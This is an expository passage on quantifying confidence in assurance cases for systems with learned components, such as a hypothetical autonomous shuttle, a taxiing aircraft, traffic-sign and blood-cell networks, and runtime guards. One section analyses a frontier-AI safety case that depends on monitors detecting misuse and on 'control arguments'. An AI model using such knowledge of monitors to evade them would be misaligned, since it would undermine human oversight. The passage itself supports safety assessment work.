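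**Dempster–Shafer theory** lets assessors leave some of their belief uncommitted. A reviewer of the shuttle's case might assign 0.7 to the claim and 0.1 to its opposite, and leave 0.2 uncommitted. The claim then has a belief of 0.7 and a plausibility of 0.9, which includes the uncommitted part. If two reviewers each assign 0.7 to the claim and leave 0.3 uncommitted, the usual combination rule, which assumes they are independent, gives a belief of 0.91. That would be far too high if both had relied on the same faulty test log.

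**Baconian counts** do not use probabilities. Developers list the defeaters they know about and report how many they have eliminated, such as four out of five. This does not mean 80% confidence, because the remaining defeater may matter more than the other four. The count also gets worse when a diligent reviewer thinks of a new defeater, even though the shuttle has not changed. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether eliminating a defeater should increase confidence or only restore the confidence people had before anyone raised it.

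### Subjective logic

Subjective logic describes an opinion with belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1. It also includes a base rate a, the probability that people would assign without any evidence. With r favourable observations and s unfavourable ones,

b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W),

where W is usually 2 and determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The projected probability, which combines everything into one number, is b + au.

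With 98 favourable observations, no unfavourable ones and a base rate of 0.5, belief is 98/100 = 0.98, disbelief is zero and uncertainty is 0.02. The projected probability is 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.99. If the observations were safe shuttle turns, 0.99 would be the probability that the next turn is safe, not the confidence that the shuttle meets its target. The remaining 1% chance of an unsafe turn would be 10,000 times the target rate.

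The three numbers are useful because they distinguish ignorance from conflicting evidence. If nobody has tested the shuttle in fog, uncertainty is 1 and the projected probability is 0.5. If half of thousands of tests in fog went well and half went badly, the projected probability is also 0.5, but uncertainty is close to 0. The developers would need to test the shuttle in fog in the first case and improve it in the second.

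In May 2026, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* extended this approach to a complete argument. The method assigns an opinion to each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and a rule to each kind of link between them. A claim may need all of its subclaims, need only one of several alternatives, or combine several sources of evidence for the same thing. Assessors also give an opinion on whether each inference is sound.

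The paper's example has three pieces of evidence, and each inference has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05. The table compares three sets of inputs.

| Evidence | Belief in the top claim | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Complete belief | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Even with perfect evidence, an uncertainty of 0.14 remains. All of it comes from the inferences, so better testing could not remove it. Lower confidence in an assumption also lowers confidence in the top claim. These patterns are sensible, but the example does not show whether claims with a belief of 0.86 are true more often than claims with a belief of 0.74. Some of the rules also require independent evidence, but according to the paper, several measurements often come from the same dataset or AI model.

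### Whether the numbers deserve trust

In a 2016 NASA report, published as a journal article in 2017, Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples for nine of the 12 techniques they examined. This does not show that the other three are sound, because they had not reproduced the inventors' example for two of them. Only two of the 12 techniques came with any empirical assessment. For most of the others, the inventors offered an example with a plausible answer, which cannot show that a technique will work in other cases.

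The logic check that Bloomfield and Rushby require before any calculation does prevent some absurd results. If the shuttle's developers had no evidence about motorcycles, the weighted average would still be about 89%. Under Assurance 2.0, they would have to reject the case before calculating the average, because one of its subclaims would have no support.

However, in one of Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples, a second piece of favourable evidence oddly reduces confidence. Assessors are 95% confident from testing, and 90% confident from an automatic analysis of the code, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. The assessors are only 90% confident that the methods are independent enough, so they multiply by 0.9 and get 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone.

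Bloomfield and Rushby take this to mean that diversity adds little when its side claim is weak. Keeping the 95% would be more reasonable, and their formula for completely overlapping evidence also gives that figure. The problem is easy to correct here, but assessors might not notice it in a large argument. Graydon and Holloway want controlled experiments or historical studies to check whether such methods work.

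Many practitioners have similar doubts. Barrett and colleagues discuss interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in assurance cases. The most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters and checklists. Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster–Shafer theory were each named by at most two people. Thirteen of the 19 had negative views of quantification, five had no opinion or an unclear one, and one was positive. Some doubted that anyone could reliably reduce the qualitative information in a piece of evidence to a single number. The positive respondent had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could usefully estimate the probabilities.

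The nineteen interviews suggest that a developer who presents a calculated confidence to a reviewer will have to defend the method used to calculate it, as well as the shuttle. They cannot establish how common the interviewees' views are, or whether their distrust of the methods is justified.

### How much work a calculation takes

Practitioners also object to the extra work. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimated this work for a Bayesian network method, a Dempster–Shafer method and their own method, Certus, which uses verbal grades of belief. They counted the decisions an assessor would make for an argument of about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, a size based on six published cases.

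| Method | Decisions in the worst case | Decisions on average | Estimated hours on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | 971 | 480 | 14 |
| Dempster–Shafer | 1,716 | 735 | 26 |
| Certus | 10,141 | 390 | 13 |

The averages assume that software supplies sensible default settings for four out of five steps. Certus has by far the highest worst case because an assessor could write a separate rule for every combination of grades. Diemert and Weber consider this an extreme case and expect assessors to use ready-made rules instead.

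The estimated hours are much less certain than the number of decisions, because Diemert and Weber didn't time anyone. They assumed 5 minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a step in the argument. At those rates, judging the evidence takes 11 of the 13 or 14 hours for Certus and the Bayesian network. The Dempster–Shafer method takes longer mainly because assessors judge each piece of evidence twice, once for the decision and once for their confidence in it. If the second judgement took a few seconds, most of the difference would disappear.

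Two or three days of work is not much for a vehicle that carries passengers, but five minutes seems far too short to justify the judgement that the shuttle's test turns represent its future traffic. The arithmetic is probably manageable, and most of the work will be in obtaining credible numbers.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues applied Assurance 2.0 to part of a hypothetical safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The top claim was that releasing a model would not pose an unacceptable risk of cyber misuse, because the model was not capable enough to pose one. Nobody can test a model on kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so part of the case depended on taking the model offline within seven days of a new kind of attack.

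That would require monitors to detect the attack within a day, developers to revise the safety case within five more days, and staff to take the model offline within another day. With illustrative inputs, confidence in these three steps was 48%, 81% and 56%. Adding the doubts gave an overall confidence of zero, while multiplying the confidences gives about 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later concluded that multiplication was correct here, because each step depends on the earlier ones succeeding.

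The calculation used seven estimates, including those for side claims, and covered only a small part of the full case. For an overall confidence of 95%, each estimate would have to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues think such high confidence would be extremely difficult to achieve, although an argument with several independent safeguards might need less confidence in each.

Barrett and colleagues therefore recommend caution with absolute probabilities and find comparisons more useful. In this example, raising confidence in detection from 48% to 90% would increase the overall figure from 22% to about 41%. Raising confidence in the revision step from 81% to 90% would increase it only to about 24%. The developers should probably work on detection first, even if all the original estimates were somewhat wrong. Barrett and colleagues also suggest considering how likely each defeater is to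 be upheld and how much effort it would take to resolve.

The estimates came from a panel of language models instead of human experts, a choice meant to make them easier to reproduce. This could make the process more transparent, but reproducible estimates can still be wrong, and models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

Doubt about the monitors is harder to deal with. Assurance 2.0 requires developers to assess the risk from any doubt they accept, but the monitors are there because nobody can foresee the attacks, so nobody can say how much damage an undetected attack would do. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience in such cases.

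Their argument from inability has also become harder to use. After the UK AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, the developers of a model like Claude Mythos 5 could hardly claim that it cannot attack. Barrett and colleagues expected more capable models to need control arguments, in which developers accept that a model could cause harm and show that their safeguards would prevent it.

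## Estimating confidence while the system operates

An assurance level and its failure target describe the shuttle's turns on average. Suppose 1% of turns take place in fog, and one in 20,000 of those is unsafe, compared with one in two million of the other turns. The overall rate is just under one in a million, so the shuttle meets its target, but a turn in fog is 100 times as likely to be unsafe as any other. When the shuttle is waiting in fog, it needs an estimate for the turn it is about to make.

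Evidence from development can also go out of date. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, distinguish static assurance, which developers gather before deployment, from dynamic assurance, which concerns whether the system still meets its safety requirements as conditions change. In their framework, monitors would track a confidence score for each claim in an assurance case and reopen the claim if its score fell below a threshold, such as 0.95. How well this worked would depend on how accurate the scores were. The researchers have so far implemented only the development phase, for an illustrative robot that inspects a nuclear store.

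### Performance in each situation

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a network that detects objects in images taken from cars. They divided the results by weather and time of day to measure how much the results under particular conditions can differ from the overall average.

| Conditions | People in the images | Share the network found |
|---|---|---|
| All conditions | 24,650 | 65% |
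| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The fog result seems to reflect a weakness in the network, although Herd and colleagues treat it mainly as a reason to collect more data. If the network found 65% of people in fog on average, and the 22 cases were independent, the chance of it finding five or fewer of them would be less than 1 in 10,000. Several of the 22 people may appear in the same image, which would weaken this evidence.

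CUBICS divides the operational design domain into situations and keeps a separate subjective-logic opinion (belief, disbelief and uncertainty) for each. Each success or failure updates the opinion for the situation in which it occurred. When the situation is uncertain, the software divides the result among the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if rain is 80% likely, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in rain and 0.2 in dry weather. The software can also combine the opinions into one overall estimate, weighted by how often each situation occurs. For people, this estimate is also 65%, but its uncertainty is about 21 times that of the pooled figure because it accounts for limited evidence in rare situations and imprecise knowledge of how often each situation occurs.

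The method depends on identifying the situation correctly. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved some clear-day results into other situations and concluded that such errors blur the differences without making the estimates falsely precise. That seems too generous for rare situations. By the method's own formulas, 22 misplaced clear-day cases, about half a percent of the clear-day total, would raise the estimate for fog from 0.25 to about 0.44 and nearly halve its uncertainty. (The original estimate is slightly above the raw 23% because the method starts from a neutral prior.)

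### Why the network's own score is not enough

Many networks already give a score with each answer. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) warn in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* that these scores are mostly not real probabilities and tend to be overconfident, because they come from the training data. Developers can calibrate them afterwards on separate data, so that answers with a score of 0.999 are right 99.9% of the time.

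Like the failure target, calibration can hold on average and fail in a particular situation. Suppose the shuttle's network gives a score of 0.999 to many gaps, 10% of them after dark. If it is wrong about 0.01% of those in daylight and 0.91% of those in the dark, the score is perfectly calibrated overall. After dark, however, the network is wrong nine times as often as the score implies. The developers might not notice such an error if the condition is rare. In the CUBICS images, less than 0.1% of the people were in fog at dawn or dusk, so they would hardly affect a calibration based on the whole set.

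More elaborate methods build the uncertainty estimate into the network or compare the outputs of several networks. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) points out that these methods need a lot of computation and generally offer no statistical guarantee. A separate estimator can use information that the network never receives, such as readings from a rain sensor or the vehicle's position.

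### Assurance measures on a taxiing aircraft

An assurance measure is the probability, calculated during operation, that a system has a stated property. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) develops one for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself. A camera on the wing films the runway, and a deep neural network with about 100 layers uses each image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error. A conventional controller steers using these estimates. The measure is the probability that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline.

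*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2023; first presented in 2019) dealt only with the network's accuracy. But an aircraft can drift off the line even if its network is accurate, so the later method models the whole system, including how the controller responds.

The estimator is a dynamic Bayesian network, which links probabilities from one moment to the next. It divides the runway's width into nine intervals and calculates the probability that the aircraft is in each. It starts from the previous position and the deep network's previous estimates, which determined how the controller steered. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on images with known positions, supplies probabilities based on the current image, and another input indicates whether that image is unusual. The estimator outputs the probability that the aircraft is in one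 of the seven intervals within 2 metres of the centreline, which was about 95% in one example. It can also forecast this probability about two seconds ahead.

The claim no longer holds once the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%. Engineers chose this threshold to balance the risk of leaving the runway against the risk of stopping too often. The aircraft's software uses the result to decide whether to continue, slow down or stop.

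The table compares the deep network's own distance estimate with the assurance measure in simulated conditions new to both. The first network was trained on clear and overcast afternoons, and the second only in clear weather.

| Network and test conditions | Positions outside 2 m detected: network / measure | Positions inside 2 m accepted: network / measure |
|---|---|---|
| First, clear, 07:30 | 95% / 100% | 85% / 100% |
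| First, clear, 10:15 | 87% / 100% | 83% / 100% |
| First, overcast, 07:30 | 85% / 100% | 87% / 100% |
| Second, overcast, 12:15 | 1% / 99% | 100% / 80% |
| Second, clear, 11:45 | 20% / 80% | 100% / 98% |

Under cloud, the second network placed the aircraft inside the limit in 99% of the images taken when it was outside. The assurance measure missed only 1% of these images, but it raised false alarms in 20% of the images taken from safe positions. Asaadi and colleagues are cautiously optimistic but admit that their validation was not exhaustive.

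The estimator's response to unfamiliar inputs is more worrying. Asaadi and colleagues designed it to spread its probability evenly across the nine intervals when the inputs do not resemble its data. Only two of those intervals are outside the limit, so the estimated chance of being outside would be 2/9, or about 22%, which is below the 30% threshold. Complete ignorance would therefore count as sufficient assurance unless another rule stopped the aircraft. The developers could avoid this by treating an even spread as a warning in itself.

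A 30% threshold may be reasonable for an aircraft that can still correct its course. With the shuttle's risk threshold of one in a million, the estimator would have to be accurate about extremely small probabilities, and a test that measures detection rates to the nearest percent provides almost no evidence of that accuracy.

### How an uncertainty wrapper works

An uncertainty wrapper treats the network as a black box and estimates from outside how likely its answer is to be wrong. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* introduced the approach in 2019, and Gerber and colleagues describe the three sources of uncertainty that it covers:

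- Model fit concerns the limits of the network itself, which ordinary testing measures.
- Input quality concerns conditions such as rain or a dirty lens, which make errors more likely.
- Scope concerns the possibility that someone is using the network outside the conditions it was built for.

To account for input quality, a decision tree divides the intended operating conditions into groups with similar error rates, such as "heavy rain, sign far away". Developers then measure the network's error rate in each group on representative data not used to build the tree. From this they calculate an upper limit on the group's error rate at a chosen confidence level. The fewer examples a group has, the further this limit is above the measured rate. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and looks up its limit. A separate model checks whether the system is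 being used within its intended scope, for example by comparing the vehicle's coordinates with a map.

Kläs and Jöckel, in *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components*, give an example in which a network recognises a 50 km/h sign. Inside the intended region, the wrapper's limit on the probability of error is 0.2% in dry weather and 1.7% in rain. The limit is 100% at coordinates in New York, which are outside that region.

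The wrapper combines the scope and quality estimates into one. A cautious method reuses the earlier bound for doubt and failure rate, treating the probability of being outside the scope as the doubt and the error rate inside the scope as the failure rate. If these are 1% and 3%, the bound is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.03, or about 4%. Model fit needs no separate term because the 3% comes from the network's actual errors, which already reflect its limits.

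Because the tree has sharp boundaries, its estimate may jump when a pedestrian's distance changes from 14.9 to 15.1 metres, although the real risk hardly changes. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother alternatives. Random forests, which average many trees, were the most promising, but they were harder to interpret and took longer to run.

### What wrappers achieved with traffic signs and blood cells

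In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) tested wrappers on series of ten images taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They added rain, darkness, motion blur and other defects to the images, using historical weather data to make the combinations realistic. The network misread 7.9% of single images. A majority vote over the images seen so far reduced the error rate to 5.6% on average, and to 3.7% by the tenth image.

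They then compared ways of estimating the uncertainty of the vote. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Miscalibration is the part of the score that comes from differences between stated and observed error rates, and overconfidence is the portion of miscalibration that comes from stated rates that were too low.

| Estimate used | Brier score | Miscalibration | Overconfidence |
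|---|---|---|---|
| Single images, no vote | 0.0661 | 0.00094 | 0.000007 |
| Vote, with the latest image's estimate | 0.0498 | 0.00112 | 0.000039 |
| Vote, with all estimates multiplied | 0.0490 | 0.00565 | 0.0056 |
| Vote, with the highest estimate | 0.0588 | 0.01002 | 0.0000005 |
| Vote, with the lowest estimate | 0.0481 | 0.00152 | 0.00018 |
| Vote, with a wrapper built for series | 0.0356 | 0.00101 | 0 |

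Multiplying the estimates gives a reasonable Brier score but by far the most overconfidence, because it treats errors on successive images as independent. As in the earlier calculation for No Entry signs, this makes the combined error very small: ten estimates of 8% would give about one in 90 billion. The wrapper built for series avoids this by also using the number of images that agree and how certain the estimates for those images were.

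That wrapper could guarantee an error rate of at most 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence, in 65.9% of cases. This improves on the average of 5.6% but is still 7,200 times the shuttle's failure target of one in a million. By the earlier formula for failure-free tests, guaranteeing that target at the same confidence would take at least 6.9 million independent examples without an error in each group given the guarantee.

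Groß and colleagues measured no overconfidence, but they drew the calibration and test images from the same kinds of conditions, all within the intended scope, and left out the scope model. The result therefore shows only that the wrapper works when its main assumption holds.

Jöckel and colleagues applied wrappers to networks that identify types of white blood cell in samples from 100 healthy donors. For natural killer cells, the best wrapper had a Brier score of 0.00429, compared with 0.00511 for a simple one, but its overconfidence was higher, at 0.00024 compared with 0.00014. Another version had a slightly worse Brier score, 0.00438, but overconfidence of only 0.00010. This version seems preferable for a safety decision, but a developer who compared only Brier scores would not have chosen it.

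The wrappers also gave a range for the proportion of each cell type in a sample. Most ranges contained the true value, but the range for sample 18 was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect that the calibration data caused this, because cells from one donor are not independent. The data included almost 2.3 million cells but only 33 donors, and the number of donors matters more for estimating how the network will perform on a new person's blood. A wrapper learns where the network disagrees with its labels, so it can also report high uncertainty where the labels are wrong and the network is right. In sample 26, where the human labelling was less accurate, the wrapper reported high uncertainty although the network was probably right.

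Both studies come largely from Fraunhofer IESE, the institute that developed wrappers and helped write DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification from January 2024 that uses wrappers as an example. The numbers are credible, but tests by other groups would be valuable.

### Updating the assurance case from safety indicators

Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use operating data to revise the claims in an assurance case and put less emphasis on any single decision. Their example is a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of about 0.96 in the claim about its performance. They then added some uncertainty to allow for possible flaws in the test data.

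A safety performance indicator compares a measurement with a threshold. Here, a frame counts as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. After every ten frames, the software converts the counts of successes and violations into an opinion and uses it to update the claim. It first adds the new evidence to the old, then moves some of the belief to disbelief, according to how strongly the ten frames indicate a violation.

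Suppose three of the ten frames are violations, and ignore the added uncertainty. The first step leaves the belief at about 0.95. The opinion about the ten frames has a disbelief of 3/12, or 0.25. If the second step moves that share of the belief, the belief falls to about 0.72. An ordinary Bayesian update would have left it at about 0.95. Herd and Heinemann chose the harsher rule because a violation should have an immediate effect, while a lack of violations is only weak evidence of safety. The result is therefore useful as an alarm, but 0.72 should not be read as the probability that the claim is true.

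The simulated car drove past roadworks in several conditions. In one scenario, the network missed several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim dropped and then recovered slowly, and by the end both belief and uncertainty were lower than at the start. A short night-time drive produced too little evidence to reduce the uncertainty much.

Under this indicator, a frame counts as a success even if the network misses four of nine cones, or if the frame contains no cones. A long drive without roadworks would therefore increase confidence in cone detection. The developers could fix this by ignoring frames without cones. The method also assumes that successive groups of ten frames are independent, but a camera taking 30 frames a second would record three groups of almost the same scene every second.

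A more basic limitation is that the simulator supplies the true position of every cone. On a real road, the software would need another way to detect that it had missed one. The shuttle's operator could use the roadside camera to check whether oncoming drivers had to brake, but that information arrives after the turn, so it could only lower confidence in the next one.

### Rare and unfamiliar situations

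An average is least informative in rare situations, where an estimator also has the least data. In the traffic-sign study, Groß and colleagues merged any group with fewer than 200 calibration examples into a larger one. This prevents unreliable estimates from a few images, but it can also average a rare, dangerous condition with a common, safe one. Keeping the small groups separate would not help much, because even 200 examples without an error only support an upper limit of about 3.4% on the error rate at 99.9% confidence.

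Conformal prediction has a similar difficulty. It replaces a single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed rate. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) explains that the standard version guarantees this rate only on average, and that guaranteeing it for each class requires separate calibration data for every class, which takes a lot of data.

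CUBICS keeps rare situations separate and reports how little evidence there is for each. Its test images contained one truck in fog at night, which the network missed. A simple count would put the detection rate at 0%, while CUBICS estimates 33% with an uncertainty of 0.67. The 33% comes mostly from the neutral prior, so it is not a sound basis for deciding whether to drive. The prior matters less for people in fog, where there were 22 cases. Changing it from very pessimistic to very optimistic raises the estimate only from 22% to 28%.

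A situation that nobody anticipated is worse, because it does not appear as a gap. CUBICS would assign it to whichever known situation looked closest, and Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate ignores anything outside their list. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) derives the list from a hazard analysis. For automated parking, the analysis traces possible collisions back to measurable conditions such as fog, light and speed, and a Bayesian network calculates confidence from current readings. This is a sensible way to choose what to measure, but like the causal models described earlier, it misses unforeseen causes.

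A wrapper's scope model is meant to detect such cases. It can easily detect that the shuttle has left its mapped route, but it is much less likely to detect a new kind of electric scooter on a familiar street. Neither the traffic-sign study nor the blood-cell study tested a scope model.

### What stops the regress

All these estimators are learned or fitted to data, so their validity is uncertain too. A second estimator could check the first, but it would also need checking. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) identifies a similar circularity, in which a system may need assured perception to provide assurance about quantities that come from perception. A wrapper that detects rain with a camera and a neural network has this problem. If dirt on the lens hides both the rain and an oncoming motorcycle, the wrapper will report good conditions when the shuttle's network is most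 likely to be wrong.

The regress is a serious objection to any claim that an estimator alone makes a learned function safe. Estimators can still be useful because they can be easier to check than the function. Asaadi and colleagues argue that their Bayesian network is simple enough for people to inspect and perhaps verify formally, which they could hardly do with a network of two million parameters. A reviewer can read a wrapper's decision tree and ask why it leaves out low sun. Developers can also give the estimator its own sources of information, such as a rain sensor that does not depend on the camera.

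People can check an estimate against observed outcomes without another estimator, which ends the regress. If a wrapper's estimated error rate for a group is at most 1%, and the network is wrong in 5% of new cases from that group, the wrapper has failed. This check relies on the judgement that the observed outcomes represent the conditions of use. The shuttle's developers already had to defend that assumption for the learned function, and adding an estimator does not remove the need to do so.

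An estimator also does not reduce the amount of testing that a strict target requires. Suppose the shuttle's function accepts a gap that is too short on one turn in 1,000, and the target is one in a million. The estimator must then catch 99.9% of these errors. To show this with 95% confidence, the developers need about 3,000 such errors, and the estimator must catch all of them. At one error per 1,000 turns, collecting them takes about 3 million turns, as many as testing the shuttle directly against the same target.

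They could collect errors faster by choosing recordings with many short gaps or by staging short gaps on a test track. The function could run during this time without controlling the shuttle. But the errors would have to resemble those that occur in service, including in fog.

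## Guards that limit what the decision function can do

A guard, which can block or replace a decision, may reduce the testing that a strict target requires, whereas an estimator does not. If the guard is simple enough, engineers can analyse every case it could encounter, so they do not have to base their confidence on failure counts alone.

Aviation engineers call the usual arrangement runtime assurance. A complex function proposes an action, a guard checks it using inputs that engineers trust, and a switch hands control to a fallback if the check fails. In the shuttle illustration, the learned function proposes "go" and the guard is a short program that reads a radar. The guard blocks the turn if the radar detects anything approaching within 120 metres, the worst-case gap calculated earlier. The fallback is to keep waiting.

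The arrangement matters for assurance levels too. Aviation practice allows a level A guard to watch over a level C function, and level C is the highest that EASA will initially accept for a learned component. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* gives three conditions for this:

- The learned function must itself reach at least level C.
- The guard must detect all of the function's failures under all operating conditions.
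- No failure of the function may disable the guard.

According to the paper, the third condition can be met by isolating the two components, but it is doubtful whether anyone can meet the first two. The shuttle's rule makes the second somewhat easier to meet, because the guard only needs to detect that something is coming, without recognising why the function is wrong.

### When the guard has to act

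A guard can block a "go" decision immediately if the shuttle has not yet moved. Once the shuttle is moving, the guard must act early enough for the fallback to reach a safe state.

Suppose the edge of the oncoming lane is 2 metres ahead when the shuttle starts. The shuttle accelerates at 1 m/s² and can brake at 4 m/s². The guard checks every 0.1 seconds, and the brakes take another 0.3 seconds to respond. If a problem arises t seconds after the start, braking begins no later than T = t + 0.4. By then the shuttle has moved T²/2 metres, and it needs another T²/8 metres to stop. It stays out of the lane only if

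T²/2 + T²/8 ≤ 2,

which means that T can be at most 1.79 seconds and t at most 1.39 seconds. The shuttle does not reach the lane until 2 seconds after the start, so the guard loses its power to keep it out 0.6 seconds earlier. With an added one-second delay, like the one in Uber's test car, the guard could deal only with problems that arise in the first 0.4 seconds.

After that, finishing the turn is often a safer fallback than stopping in the lane, so the first check has to cover the whole turn. The guard therefore uses a worst-case gap.

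The comparison between guard and function can also fail because of timing. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* points out that a learned function may run on faster hardware than its guard, so the two can get out of sync. If the guard's radar reading is 0.2 seconds old, a car approaching at 20 m/s is 4 metres closer than the reading shows.

### What needless interventions cost

The 120-metre rule blocks many safe turns. Suppose cars travelling at 14 m/s arrive at random, one every 4 seconds on average, and the learned function accepts every gap longer than 5 seconds. The guard then blocks about 59% of the turns the function proposes, almost all of them safe, which adds about 1.4 needless waits for each completed turn. If each wait carries a 10 in a million chance of a serious incident behind the shuttle, as assumed earlier, the guard adds about 14 incidents per million turns.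 This is much better than one unsafe turn in 1,000, but still 14 times the target limit for unsafe turns.

An unnecessary intervention can be far more dangerous than waiting. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that went into a succession of stalls in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as implausible, and therefore as a sign of a faulty data connection. The aircraft was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, so checking its code more thoroughly would not have helped.

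A guard can be less conservative if it uses worst-case values only when they are needed. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (Groß, Adler and colleagues, 2022) considers a vehicle that follows another and uses a learned estimate of the front vehicle's grip. If the estimate is too uncertain, a supervisor replaces it with the highest possible grip, which assumes that the front vehicle can stop very quickly. With Intel's values from the earlier calculation, the shuttle keeps 42 metres behind a car that could brake at 8 m/s². If the car's estimated grip allowed only 4 m/s², 30 metres would be enough.

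They also propose versions that accept more uncertainty in less risky situations. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* objects that this conflicts with aviation's principle of keeping margins for unforeseeable conditions, and that many small reductions in those margins can add up over time. The objection seems right for the shuttle's turn, which may look least risky when the sensors have missed a motorcycle.

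### Multiplying two small probabilities

Suppose the learned function proposes an unsafe turn once in 1,000 turns, and the guard would miss a short gap equally often. Multiplying these rates to get a joint failure rate of one in a million is valid only if the failures are independent, and the same turns may be hard for both. For example, if each fails only in heavy spray, which affects 1% of turns, and fails on 10% of those turns, each still has an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. Even if their failures in spray are independent of each other, they fail together on one turn in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate obtained by multiplying.

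Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by changing what they measure about the second channel. They call a channel perfect if it contains no fault that could ever cause a critical failure, however long it operates. Let p_A be the probability that the first channel fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the second channel is imperfect. Then

P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

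The system can fail only if the learned function fails and the guard is imperfect, because a perfect guard would catch the failure. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect guard misses every failure of the learned function. Whether the guard is imperfect does not change from turn to turn, so knowing it does not help predict whether the learned function will fail on a given turn. The two events are therefore independent once p_A and p_B are known, and their probabilities can be multiplied.

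If each figure is one in 1,000, the bound is one in a million, which is the shuttle's target. By the earlier formula, the developers need about 3,000 failure-free turns to support the learned function's figure with 95% confidence. One shuttle could make those turns in 50 days, but would take 137 years to test directly against the target.

The guard's figure has to come from a different kind of evidence, such as a formal specification, a proof that the software meets it, and tests without a failure. If the final tests reveal a failure, the claim of perfection is false and engineers have to replace the guard. Littlewood and Rushby think values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 are credible for thoroughly verified software, but they admit nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Their example uses one in 100, which would give the shuttle a bound of one in 100,000.

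Assessors will also be unsure of both figures. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) extended the analysis to this case in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, which led to the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the shuttle's assessors have 5% doubt about each figure of one in 1,000, they can be at least 90% confident in a combined figure of one in a million. The rule holds however the two doubts are related, but 90% is well below the confidence that the earlier calculations required.

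The result does not help with a learned guard. Nobody could plausibly claim that a neural network for detecting motorcycles will never miss one.

### How shared parts defeat the argument

Some faults can affect both channels at once. To allow for them, Littlewood and Rushby add C, the assessors' probability of a common fault, and assume that such a fault always makes the system fail:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B.

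Here P_A and P_B are the assessors' estimates of the two probabilities, assuming no common fault. With C at one in 100,000, P_A at one in 1,000 and P_B at one in 100, the bound is about two in 100,000. British guidance for civil nuclear plants recommends claiming a probability no lower than one in 100,000 for common causes. With C at that value and one in 1,000 for each channel, the shuttle's bound is 11 in a million, nearly all of it from C.

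Shared sensors can make the guard and the learned function fail together. Suppose the guard took its distances from the learned function's perception software instead of a radar, and that software missed an oncoming motorcycle on one turn in 10,000. The guard would approve those turns even if its own code had no faults, and the shuttle could miss its target by a factor of 100. Littlewood and Rushby argue that engineers can keep the risk from shared parts small in aircraft by designing those parts carefully. A separate radar would also reduce the risk for the shuttle, although a van can hide a motorcycle from both the radar and the camera.

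A shared mistake about what the system should do is harder to design out. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A fault in the fuel control computer kept its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the aircraft discarded its warning unless both control computers had failed. The designers had misjudged how to tell whether a control computer was working properly, and this mistake disabled both the control system and the warning.

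Littlewood and Rushby therefore want guards to check properties taken directly from the system's safety case, such as an acceptable distribution of fuel between the tanks. If the shuttle's engineers instead based the guard on the learned function's requirements, it would share any omission in them, such as failing to cover the ambulance approaching from behind.

### Whether to trust the learned parts

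Bloomfield and Rushby describe two perspectives on assuring systems that contain learned functions. The dependability perspective is to trust the learned parts as little as possible and rely on guards. The trustworthiness perspective is to try to assure the learned parts themselves, through their data, training and testing. They favour the first but see merit in both.

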